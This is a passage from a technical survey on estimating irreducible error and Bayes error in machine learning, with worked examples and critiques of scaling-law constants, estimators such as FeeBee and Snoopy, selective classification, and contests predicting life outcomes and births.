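The same fault made the stated uncertainty far too small. The reported interval for one exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again and found an interval more than forty times as wide. The interval became too narrow again when every resampled fit started from the original answer, which is a common shortcut.

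### Whether the constant is the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches this interpretation, and *Effective Frontiers* (2026) builds a theory of scaling on it.

Expected log loss is the sum of conditional entropy and KL divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses this split to identify the constant term in a learning curve with the best possible loss. If growing models and datasets remove the whole divergence, only the entropy is left.

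Barkeshli and colleagues support this with simpler sources of text. In one, a fixed table gives the probability of each token given the previous one. They show that the expected log loss of a learner that counts pairs in D tokens is the entropy plus a term proportional to 1/D and smaller terms, so the constant here is exactly the entropy. They also trained transformers on text from this table, on text generated by small transformers, and on web pages. The lowest fitted constants were 5.40 for the table, 4.04 and 3.81 for text from one-layer and two-layer transformers, and 3.18 for the web pages. This order is expected because text with more structure is easier to predict.

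One of several objections concerns context, the preceding text that the model can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that each context length has its own conditional entropy, and that more context can only lower it. According to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), even an ideal predictor reaches the entropy rate of the language only as the context grows without limit.

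This limit may be reached only at long context lengths. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English from people's guesses and thought that it levelled off at about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner et al., 2025) found that language models' loss often kept falling up to at least 10,000 characters. The loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so part of the fall could come from models using long contexts better than short ones. Even so, a constant fitted at one context length is at best the entropy for that length.

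The constant also depends on the model family. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the two-variable formula to two-layer transformers with 100 tokens of context, they got 2.80 for the same web text that had given 3.18. These values cannot both be the text's entropy. A two-layer network may never match a deeper one, however wide it is, so part of either constant could be approximation error. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that natural language has no intrinsic entropy, because no true probability distribution generates it. An evaluator can avoid that objection by defining the distribution as random draws from a particular collection of documents, but the entropy then describes only that collection.

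The most damaging objection in practice is that the estimated constant depends on the choice of formula. Luo and colleagues fitted the formula above to results from 117 models of computer code and obtained a constant of 0.2193. They then fitted the Farseer formula, in which the effect of data depends on model size, to the same results, and the constant was practically zero. The Farseer formula fitted slightly better and predicted three larger runs with errors of 0.1–1.0%, compared with 1.7–3.5% for the other formula.

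The two formulas also give different estimates of how much loss more data would remove. For a model with 2.3 billion parameters and 341 billion training tokens, the measured loss was 0.254. The first formula estimates that more data would remove about 0.028 of it, and Farseer estimates 0.056.

Luo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a limit near zero. Almost every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a finite collection, so the next token is fully determined within that collection. But the same reasoning would give a limit near zero for a long record of coin flips, where every long sequence is also unique and the next flip is still unpredictable. They measured the loss on code that was not in the training data, and uniqueness in the training data does not make new code predictable. The better fit is evidence against 0.2193 as a floor, but not evidence that code has no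 entropy.

The constant is therefore best treated as an uncertain estimate of the lowest loss for a particular text collection, context length and kind of model. For example, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) interprets its constant as conditional entropy but repeats the analysis with other values. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated constant of 0.593 bits per byte and varies it up to 0.638, the lowest loss any model had achieved in the same setting.

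### Examples in a prompt

The same formula may not apply when the examples go into a prompt, because the model's weights stay fixed. Dai and colleagues measured how two models in ProbabilityBench, the decision model Jev and the ordinary language model GPT-5.6 Luna, responded to 0, 10, 25 and 50 labelled examples. Each longer prompt included the examples from the shorter ones. They drew three sets of examples and tested each model on 500 cases per set in each world, withholding one fact from the memos in peer review and credit risk.

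In peer review, Jev's average KL divergence from the true probabilities fell from 0.248 nats with no examples to 0.203 with 50. Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna with no examples was slightly better than Jev with 50, but Luna with 50 was worse than a predictor that always reports the overall acceptance rate, which has a divergence of 0.36.

The pattern differed in the other worlds. Both models improved in credit risk, Jev more than Luna. In the safety audit, Jev hardly changed, while Luna again did best with no examples. Luna's results varied considerably between the three sets.

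KL divergence has a minimum of zero, so irreducible error cannot explain Luna's rise. A lack of information is also an unlikely cause. Extra examples cannot make an optimal learner worse on average across tasks, because it could always ignore them. Luna probably used the examples badly, though the experiment does not show how.

A curve that falls with n cannot describe Luna's results in peer review. Even for Jev, the limit is uncertain. The formula must change to include a prompt with no examples, because n^−b is infinite at n = 0. One option is c + a/(n + m), where m represents what the model knew beforehand. Jev's two end values fit this exactly with a limit c of 0.19 if m is 10, or 0.02 if m is 200. The results at 10 and 25 examples could narrow this range only if the variation between sets of examples is small compared with the bend in the curve.

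An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model's results with 25 examples would improve with 500, or that one model's curve applies to another model or task. It is safer to test each model at the prompt length its users will have, with many different sets of examples. Nor can an evaluator use a prompt curve to predict the effect of further training, which changes the weights and can improve how well the model uses the same examples.

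## Checking an estimate of the best possible error

Evaluators can estimate the Bayes error with a nearest-neighbour range, an average of soft labels or the limit of a learning curve, but these estimates often disagree. Before relying on a method, they can test it on artificial tasks whose Bayes error is known. They can also change real data in a way that has a predictable effect on the Bayes error, and check whether the estimate changes accordingly.

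### Simulations with a known answer

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tests estimators on artificial two-class tasks with Bayes errors spread evenly from 1% to 49%. The tasks use four arrangements of the classes. In the simplest, each class is one Gaussian cluster. In the second, three clusters of one class alternate with two of the other. In the third, one class has three clusters and the other is spread around the surface of a sphere. In the hardest, which resembles a bull's-eye, one class forms the centre and an outer sphere, and the other forms a sphere between them.

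For each task they calculated the true Bayes error from about a million simulated cases. They then ran every estimator more than 2,500 times for each combination of arrangement, sample size and number of features. They aimed for the middle 95% of an estimator's errors to span less than five percentage points. The table shows this span for the most accurate estimator, with 2,500 cases per class.

| Arrangement | 2 features | 4 features | 10 features |
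|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster against one | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Three clusters against two | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Three clusters against a sphere | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Bull's-eye | 2.6 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

The first row leaves out a naive Bayes classifier, whose assumptions happen to match that arrangement. With 5,000 cases in total, the best possible predictor's error rate would span about 2.3 points by chance alone, so with two features the estimators could hardly have done better. They needed 1,000 cases per class to meet the target in all four arrangements with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. With six features, no estimator met the target on the bull's-eye at any sample size tested.

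Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall, but the best formula depended on the number of features. With few features, the nearest-neighbour error itself, which is an upper bound in theory, worked best. With more features it was too high, and the theoretical lower bound or the midpoint of the two bounds usually did better. When one class had three clusters and the other had two, with 20 features and 1,000 cases per class, the upper bound ranged from 10.4 points too high to 0.3 too low. The lower bound ranged from 5.0 points too high to 9.6 too low, so it often exceeded the best possible error.

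Kernel density estimation, which builds a smooth density for each class from its cases, was accurate with two features but failed with ten. With ten features, its typical error was 28 points even with the best of five smoothing settings, about the same as always estimating zero.

More data did not always help. With two features, the typical error of a new density method introduced by Wheat and colleagues rose from 4.6 to 5.7 points as the sample grew from 500 to 2,500 cases per class. Its estimates varied less with the extra cases, but they were biased. The bias of most methods also changed with the true Bayes error, the arrangement and the number of features, so a correction worked out on one task could make the estimate worse on another.

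These sample sizes are a rough guide at best. Every feature in the simulations helped to separate the classes, whereas real data may contain features that an evaluator could drop. But a span of five points, which may be tolerable when the Bayes error is 25%, is useless when it is 3%.

### Why sparse neighbourhoods push the range too high

Dai and colleagues ran a similar check in the peer-review and credit-risk worlds of ProbabilityBench. They split each sample in half and used one half to classify the other, by either the nearest neighbour or a vote of the nearest five. They then converted the classification error into a range for the Bayes error. With 4,000 cases, ranges wholly above the true value were most common when the inputs included every fact.

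In the peer-review world with no facts withheld, the Bayes error is 0.034. If every paper had a neighbour with the same type and qualities, the outcomes of the paper and its neighbour would differ in at most 6.6% of pairs (2 × 0.034 × 0.966), so the lower end of the one-neighbour range would be at or below 0.034. But the type and eight qualities have 19,683 possible combinations, and the reference half contains only 2,000 papers. More than three quarters of papers have no exact match in it.

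The nearest neighbour therefore usually differs in at least one quality, which may put it on the other side of the acceptance threshold. If this raised the disagreement rate to 15%, the range would be 0.082 to 0.15. Its lower end would be more than twice the true Bayes error, because the formula treats every disagreement as if it came from two papers with the same η.

The distance measure probably made this worse. A difference in submission month, which is irrelevant, adds as much to the distance between two papers as a difference in technical validity. A difference between evidence ratings of 2.0 and 3.8 adds only a tenth as much to the squared distance, although evidence is among the most important qualities. Removing the irrelevant details lowered the estimates, but they were still too high when every fact was visible. Larger samples reduced the error only slowly.

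### Adding a known amount of noise to real data

Comparing an estimate with the error of the best known model, as Theisen and colleagues did, can show only that the estimate is too high. It cannot show which of two estimates is more accurate when both are below the model's error, and a method that always estimates zero would pass.

Renggli and colleagues designed FeeBee to get more information from the same model. They replace a fraction ρ of the labels with labels drawn uniformly at random from all C classes, then rerun the estimator. A random label can match the original, so with two classes only about half of the replaced labels change.

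If the most likely class at an input has probability m, its probability after the replacement is (1 − ρ)m + ρ/C. Every other class's probability changes by the same formula, so their order stays the same and so does the best answer. That answer is wrong with average probability R on an original label, where R is the Bayes error, and with probability 1 − 1/C on a random one. The new Bayes error is therefore

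(1 − ρ)R + ρ(1 − 1/C) = R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R)

With R = 0.10, ρ = 0.4 and two classes, this is 0.10 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.10) = 0.26. With ten classes it is 0.42, because a random label is then wrong 90% of the time.

On real data R is unknown, but it lies between zero and s, the expected error of the best known model. Substituting zero and s for R in the formula gives bounds on the new Bayes error. The table uses two classes, with R = 0.10 and s = 0.12.

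| Share of labels replaced | Lower limit | True Bayes error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.260 | 0.272 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.424 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The limits get closer together as ρ rises, so a method that always answers 0.05 passes at first but soon fails.

Many estimators give a lower and an upper value for the Bayes error, and FeeBee scores them separately. For the lower value, it plots the value against ρ and measures the area between this curve and the limits wherever the curve goes below the lower limit or above the upper one. It then multiplies the total area by 2C/(C − 1), so that an estimator that always returns zero scores exactly 1. It scores the upper value the same way. An estimator that always gives the true Bayes error scores zero on both, provided that s is a valid upper bound.

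### How seven estimators scored

Renggli and colleagues applied FeeBee to three image datasets and three sets of reviews, using eleven noise levels and repeating each run five or ten times. These are the scores for the lower value, where smaller is better. A dash means no score, apparently because the method ran out of memory or time.

| Estimator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | SST2 | Yelp |
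|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several nearest neighbours | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Henze–Penrose divergence | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 | – |
| One-neighbour error from the labels of several | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | – |
| Class shares among neighbours | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | – | 0.42 | – |
| Extrapolated neighbour error | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | – |
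| Kernel density | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Nearest neighbours did best here, as they did in the simulations, but their upper values were much worse than their lower values. On CIFAR-10, the one-neighbour method scored 0.05 for its lower value and 0.37 for its upper value, which was mostly too high. No method had the best upper value on every dataset.

These scores make the estimators look better than they are, because Renggli and colleagues chose the settings for each one with hindsight, including the method of compressing pictures or text into features. They also tried choosing the settings that gave the lowest estimate on the original labels, which an evaluator could do without FeeBee. This hardly changed the scores for one neighbour or the Henze–Penrose divergence, but it raised the kernel density score by as much as 0.69.

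A method can get a good FeeBee score and still estimate R badly. Suppose R is 0.10 and s is 0.12, and a method behaves as if R were 0.02, giving 0.02 on the original labels and 0.212 at ρ = 0.4. Its estimates stay within the limits at every noise level, so it gets a perfect score of zero, although its estimate for the original data is a fifth of the true value. FeeBee tests whether a method responds correctly to added noise, and it can miss a bias that shrinks as the noise grows. Ushio and colleagues point out that it detects a constant bias, because the gap between the limits eventually becomes smaller than the bias. Resampling the data cannot reveal such a bias, since it measures only how much the estimates vary.

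### When the upper limit is wrong

FeeBee's usefulness depends on its value of s. If the best known model is weak, the limits are too wide to catch most faults. On Yelp, where s was 27.8%, the method using several neighbours got a perfect lower score although it clearly failed to follow the added noise. On the other five datasets, where s was below 4%, changing it by up to a quarter had almost no effect on the conclusions.

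A value of s that is too low does more damage, because it penalizes correct estimates. Dai and colleagues warn that a model's test error is an upper bound on the Bayes error only if the model has not overfitted the test set, which is hard to guarantee for language models and for agents that might find the answers. Suppose R is 0.10, but a model that has seen some of the test answers has an error of 0.02. At ρ = 0.4, the upper limit is then 0.212, which is below the true Bayes error of 0.26. On this two-class task, a method that always estimated the Bayes error correctly would score 0.16, while one that behaved as if R were 0.01 would get a perfect score of 0.

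Chance can cause a milder version of the same problem. SST2 has only 872 test cases, so its best published error of 3.2% has a standard error of 0.6 points. Choosing the lowest of many published results also favours models that did well on that test set by chance. A safer value of s is the upper end of a confidence interval for one model's error on new cases labelled in the same way as the original data.

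### Uneven noise

FeeBee's formula is exact for the noise it adds, but real labelling errors are rarely so even. Annotators confuse some classes more than others and make more mistakes on ambiguous cases. With two classes, changing a label with probability f at one input raises the error of the best answer there by f × |2η − 1|. The increase per changed label is 0.8 for type A in the opening example (η = 0.9) and 0.2 for type B (η = 0.6). The same number of wrong labels can therefore have very different effects on the Bayes error, depending on which inputs are mislabelled.

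In their work on Snoopy, Renggli and colleagues extended the formula to noise that depends on the true class. Let t(a, b) be the probability that a case of class b gets the label a, let y* be the most likely class at an input, and let p(b) be the probability of class b there. The new Bayes error is

R + E[(1 − t(y\*, y\*)) p(y\*)] − E[sum over b ≠ y\* of t(y\*, b) p(b)]

The first expectation covers cases where the best answer was right before noise changed the label, and the second covers cases where it was wrong but noise changed the label to match it.

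For types A, B and C, suppose 10% of the 1s become 0s and the 0s stay the same. The Bayes error rises from 0.21 to 0.21 + 0.063 − 0.004 = 0.269. Noise that changed the same number of labels but flipped 1s and 0s at equal rates would raise it only to 0.249.

This formula assumes that the noise doesn't change which class is most likely at each input. If 20% of the 1s became 0s, the probability of label 1 for type B would fall from 0.6 to 0.48, and the best answer would change to 0. The formula would then give 0.328 instead of the true value, 0.316. The formula also doesn't cover noise that depends on the individual case, such as extra mistakes on blurred pictures.

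On real data the probabilities p(b) are unknown, so Renggli and colleagues could calculate only lower and upper limits on the best possible error. They used CIFAR-N, versions of the CIFAR datasets that contain real annotators' mistakes and include estimates of how often annotators confused each pair of classes. In the CIFAR-100 version, the annotators' error rate was 8% for one class and 85% for another. The resulting limits were about 6% and 92%, a range so wide that Snoopy's estimate falling within it is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

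Evenly spread noise is still a reasonable first test. Renggli and colleagues chose it because it needs few assumptions and separates good estimators from bad ones. But an estimator that passes may still be inaccurate when the uncertainty is concentrated near the boundary between classes. Wheat and colleagues simulated classes that overlap in this way because this was closer to the engineering data they cared about.

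The choice of noise can also change which estimator looks better. Ushio and colleagues extended FeeBee to the lowest balanced error and the highest AUC, and let the evaluator choose how often the random labels are 1. They compared two formulas for the lowest balanced error on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. One formula scored better when half the random labels were 1, but the other scored better when they averaged the scores over many different shares of 1s. They favour the average because it agreed best with the formulas' measured variances. This is a sensible reason, but it does not establish which formula is closer to the truth.

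### Which way the estimate is likely to be wrong

A method that fails these tests can still be useful if the evaluator knows the direction of its error. For Snoopy's one-neighbour estimate, Renggli and colleagues separate the causes:

average estimate = Bayes error + information lost in compression + effect of distant neighbours − slack in the lower-bound formula

None of the last three amounts is negative. In the paper's experiments, the first two of these usually outweighed the slack, so the estimates were usually too high. Snoopy therefore tries many ways of compressing the inputs and reports the lowest estimate, which is a good rule only if all the estimates are too high.

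These errors can also cancel. For types A, B and C, the one-neighbour limit puts the lower end of the range at 0.182, which is 0.028 below the true Bayes error. If compression and distant neighbours together happened to add 0.028, the estimate would be exactly right. More data would then bring the neighbours closer and push the estimate below the true Bayes error.

### What to report with an estimated floor

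- The inputs that the estimate assumes a model can see, the loss, and any compression of the inputs.
- The process that produced the labels, including what the annotators saw and whether the labels used to score models came from the same process.
- The assumptions behind the method, such as similar probabilities for similar inputs or soft labels in the right order, with the results of any test on artificial data or with added noise.
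- The number of cases, the number of labels per case and the number of features.
- The expected direction of the bias and the reason for it, such as distant neighbours making the estimate too high or few annotators per item making it too low.
- An interval for sampling noise, and separately the range of estimates from other reasonable methods and settings. A nearest-neighbour range is not a confidence interval, and its ends need intervals of their own.

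## What an evaluator may conclude from the parts

Once an evaluator has a model's error, an estimate of the floor and a learning curve, most results fit one of five patterns. The table applies only after the evaluator has accounted for test-sampling error and the uncertainty of the floor.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it does not support | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High floor, small excess | The model uses these inputs nearly as well as any predictor could | The outcome would stay unpredictable with other inputs | Whether recording something new lowers the error |
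| Low floor, large excess | Better predictions from the same inputs are possible | A better learner could make them from the examples available | The unavoidable learning error, then the learning curve |
| Excess shrinks with more training data | Part of the excess is estimation error | The excess will shrink to zero | Larger samples, and the range of limits that fit the curve |
| Excess does not shrink with more data | More examples of the same kind would hardly help this learner | The remaining error is irreducible | A richer model family, longer training, and a second estimate of the floor |
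| Score better than the floor | Luck, leaked answers or a wrong floor | The model has beaten the limit | New test cases, labelled by the same process |

An evaluator doesn't need to know the floor to tell whether the excess shrinks, because the floor cancels when one error is subtracted from another. The size of the excess is less certain. If the estimated floor is 0.05 too low, even the best possible predictor will appear to have an excess of 0.05 that no amount of data removes.

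### An invented evaluation of two models

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models predict which loans will default and which parcels will arrive late. The tasks are artificial, so the evaluator knows that the Bayes error is 0.20 for loans and 0.04 for parcels. Each test set has 10,000 cases, so each error rate has a standard error of about 0.004 or less.

| Task and model | Error with 5,000 training cases | Excess | Error with 20,000 training cases |
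|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, model A | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Loans, model B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.215 |
| Parcels, model A | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.115 |
| Parcels, model B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Going by raw error, both models are much worse at loans, and a manager might tell the developers to work on those first. But perfect learning would save model A only 2 errors per 100 loans, compared with 8 per 100 parcels. Both models have more room for improvement on parcels. (Whether the parcels deserve the effort is a different question, since a missed default probably costs more than a late parcel.)

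Quadrupling the data removes two thirds of model B's excess on parcels, so collecting more parcels is worthwhile. Model A hardly improves with more data, so its developers should try a richer model family or longer training. They can be confident that a better model is possible because model B reaches 0.06 from the same inputs.

With real data, the evaluator would have only estimates of the floors. Model A has more excess error on parcels than on loans if the floor for loans is more than 0.10 above the floor for parcels. If the plausible ranges were 0.12 to 0.21 for loans and 0.02 to 0.06 for parcels, the difference could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.19, and the evaluator could not tell which task had more excess error. The comparison between A and B on the same task would still hold, because it does not use the floor.

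### Unequal errors between groups

The same confusion arises when a model makes more errors for one group of people than for another. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits each group's error into noise N, bias B and variance V, and writes the gap between groups 0 and 1 as

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Noise is the lowest expected error that any model could achieve for the group with the available features, and variance is the error that comes from training on a limited sample. Under squared loss, expected error is the sum of the noise, bias and variance terms. For error rates, noise and variance must be weighted, and the weights can be negative because a random change in the label or the prediction sometimes makes a usually wrong prediction correct.

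A simple case shows why the split matters. Suppose a model predicts each person's outcome with the average of n earlier outcomes from the same group. If the outcomes have variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n). We can compare group 1 with two possible versions of group 2.

| Group | Outcome variance | Training cases | Expected error | With ten times the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
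| Group 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.010 | 1.001 |
| Group 2, if it has few cases | 1.00 | 10 | 1.100 | 1.010 |
| Group 2, if it is noisier | 1.09 | 100 | 1.101 | 1.091 |

In both versions, group 2's error is about 0.09 higher than group 1's. Collecting ten times as many cases from group 2 alone closes the gap in the first version but only reduces it to 0.081 in the second. The 2018 paper proves that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless it gets additional information or accepts more bias or variance than the best predictor. Here, without new inputs, equalizing the errors means deliberately making predictions for group 1 worse.

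Groups with equal errors can also have very different amounts of excess error. A group with an outcome variance of 0.918 and only ten training cases would have an error of 1.010, the same as group 1, but about nine times as much excess error.

An evaluator can measure variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Bayes error is harder to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a study of variance in fair classification, notes that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly because they do not have the best possible classifier. The problem is worse for small groups, whose members have fewer close neighbours, which raises nearest-neighbour estimates of the group's Bayes error. The group may then look noisy when it is only short of data, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that more data could not help. Having several labels per person avoids this difficulty,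 and the soft-label method in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* can then estimate what is achievable for each group.

A group's errors may be unfair or avoidable even when its noise is high. A questionnaire written with one group in mind may collect less relevant information about another, and better questions would then lower the second group's Bayes error.

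### Models that decline to answer

Selective classifiers answer only the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to a person. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why these classifiers fall short of an ideal one. The ideal classifier has the same overall accuracy, a, but answers every case it would get right before any case it would get wrong. *Coverage*, c, is the share of cases answered. The ideal classifier's accuracy on the answered cases is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is greater than a.

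For types A, B and C from the opening example, the best labels have an overall accuracy of 0.79. At a coverage of 0.5, the ideal accuracy is therefore 1. If a classifier ranks the types correctly, it answers only type A and is right 90% of the time. Its gap of 0.10 from the ideal comes entirely from chance in the labels. A classifier with the same labels but a bad ranking might answer types B and C instead, and it would be right only 68% of the time. Its gap of 0.32 consists of 0.10 from chance and 0.22 from ranking.

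Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap with five terms: Bayes noise, approximation error, ranking error, statistical noise, and a remainder for incomplete optimisation and changes in the data. Their approximation term compares the model's probability of being right with η, but it should use the larger of η and 1 − η. The bound holds with this correction. To see the error in the printed version, suppose η is 0.2 everywhere and a model always answers 1. At a coverage of 0.2 its gap is 0.8, but the printed terms for noise, approximation and ranking add up to only 0.2.

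Even then, the terms are not shares of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot average the Bayes noise over the cases the model chose to answer. For the classifier that answers types B and C, that average is 0.32, and the ranking term adds 0.22. The resulting bound of 0.54 exceeds the gap of 0.32 because the formula counts part of the damage from bad ranking twice.

Their experiments change one condition at a time.

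| Source | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The overlap of two artificial crescent-shaped classes, and the share of CIFAR images with the most annotator disagreement | Noisier cases gave lower accuracy at the same coverage |
| Approximation error | The model, from logistic regression to a small neural network on the crescents, and among three networks on two image datasets | More flexible models came closer to the ideal |
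| Ranking error | The confidence score, for three networks on CIFAR-100 | Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap, while averaging five networks reduced it most |
| Changed data | Shifted crescents, corrupted pictures, and cancer images from a different hospital system | The gap grew as the change became more severe |

The calibration result is the most useful of these. If an adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the model still answers the same cases at each coverage level, so the adjustment cannot reduce the gap. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes, but the effect is small.

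The other comparisons isolate their sources less cleanly. Pictures that annotators disagree about may also be harder to learn, and a bigger network usually both chooses and ranks its answers better. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. The only sample size in their statistical term is that of the evaluation set, and none of the main experiments varies it. Training on too few cases therefore has no term of its own and falls under "approximation error", which in their usage covers everything that makes the trained model's answers worse than the best ones. An evaluator who finds a large approximation error should plot a learning curve before moving to a bigger model.

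### A prediction contest about children's lives

In all these examples someone could at least estimate the floor. The hardest cases have thousands of inputs per person and one outcome each. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest of this kind, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Participants had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between birth and age 9. They also had six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest.

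The organisers scored the 160 teams by R², which is 0 for predicting the training average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

These scores do not show how much better anyone could have done. The winning R² of 0.19 for grades would be 76% of what was achievable if the best possible predictor had an R² of 0.25, but only 24% if it had 0.80. The agreement between teams doesn't show how close they came to that limit, because they all learned from the same 2,121 families and could all have missed the same patterns. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that the contest supports the claim that predictions from the data typically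 available will be poor, but not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

### What the families said

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed the families to look for the causes of the errors. They focused on grades, measured as a self-reported average from 1.00 to 4.00. They split the expected squared error into the floor, which they call *irreducible error*, and the excess, which they call *learning error*.

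Their preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), describes how they chose the families. In each of three cities, they divided the children into thirds by predicted grade. From each third they chose the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and three others at random from different parts of the remaining range. This gave 45 families. Some refused and two were replaced, which left 40. In total, 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, but a second interviewer did and could ask questions at the end.

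Lundberg and colleagues found three sources of irreducible error, which these children illustrate.

| Child | Actual grade | Predicted grade | What the interview revealed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 1.75 | 3.15 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games | An event after age 9 |
| Lola | 3.75 | 3.04 | A neighbour and several relatives kept her life stable | A fact the survey did not record |
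| Hennessey | 1.25 | 2.71 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the lowest survey answer, "not very close" | A fact the survey recorded too coarsely |

The researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Each omitted question seemed to matter for only a few children.

The argument about learning error rests on the size of the problem rather than on the interviews. Even if an expert cut the features to 1,000 and allowed only a linear model with pairwise interactions, the model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from the contest's 2,121 training cases. More data can raise or lower the total error, depending on what is added. Extra cases would lower only the learning error, while extra features would lower the irreducible error but might raise the learning error.

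The interviews are good evidence that these sources of error exist, but not of how large each one is. The predicted grades came from the winning model, and nobody knows the true average grade for children with the same records. If that average was 2.50 for children like Charles, nearly half of his 1.40-point miss was estimation error, and the basement explains only the rest. With 12,942 variables, practically no two children have the same record, so the average can't be estimated from matching children. People can also find a reason for almost any surprising grade once they know it. Keeping the lead interviewer uninformed reduces that risk, but other children may have had similar upheavals and still got the grades the model predicted.

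### Whether anyone can know the limit

Yan and Rahal (2025) object to the word "irreducible" in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, a short paper that responds to Lundberg and colleagues by name. They write the true outcome as a sum:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from better-measured outcomes + gain from better inputs + random error

Only the last term is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from randomness that no knowledge could remove. The three gains are *epistemic* because they come from things researchers do not yet know or measure. The error from Hennessey's coarse survey answer counts as irreducible for Lundberg and colleagues, who hold the survey fixed, but as reducible for Yan and Rahal, who do not.

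Much of the dispute is about wording. Lundberg and colleagues write that irreducible error can fall if someone changes the task, for example by adding features. Yan and Rahal accept that the contest was hard with the available information, and call the interviews "immensely promising". Both groups think a longer interval between inputs and outcome makes prediction harder.

Lundberg and colleagues speculate that low predictability will be the norm for life outcomes in long-running surveys. Yan and Rahal reply that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future" and that nobody can know how close current models are to the ceiling. They are right about the ceiling for all conceivable inputs, because nobody can tell from existing data what new measurements would add. But researchers can sometimes estimate the limit for a fixed set of inputs, as Fudenberg and colleagues did using repeated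 answers to the same lottery. Yan and Rahal's suggestion that lives may become trivial to predict is no better supported than the opposite view.

The sum of the parts also leaves out measurement error in the outcome. It is defined against the true outcome, but a test set contains only the recorded one. If self-reported grades include an independent error with variance 0.1, every model's measured squared error rises by 0.1, even if the model is perfect.

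Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both learning error and measurement error in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*. They predicted 484 outcomes from the same study of families, training up to 15,160 models for each, and have so far used half of the families. The median R² was 0.03, only slightly higher than that of a regression on a single feature. For 31% of the outcomes, that regression beat the model their procedure had selected, even though the regression was one of the candidates. Some of those reversals are probably chance, but they suggest that 2,121 families were too few to choose reliably between models. Outcomes that combined several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. Errors in single answers partly cancelling could explain this difference, though the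 combined outcomes also covered different subjects.

### A simulated ceiling for predicting births

Nobody has published a formal reply to Yan and Rahal, but both later joined Salganik and many others on a study that tries to measure part of the randomness, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026). The study describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They had a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and some teams also had government registers covering about six million.

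The score was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted parents who had a child and the share of actual parents whom the model identified. To estimate the best possible F1, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Partnered people who wanted a child tried to conceive every month, with realistic probabilities of conception and pregnancy loss. Contraceptive failures caused 1% to 17% of births. The researchers then fitted a model using age, partnership and intentions, so its remaining errors came from chance.

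| Data | Best F1 in the contest | Simulated ceiling, 17% of births from contraceptive failure | Simulated ceiling, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The register models were far below both ceilings. The survey result is less clear because the holdout set had only 395 people. The interval for the best survey model, 0.68 to 0.83, overlaps the interval for the lower ceiling, 0.81 to 0.92.

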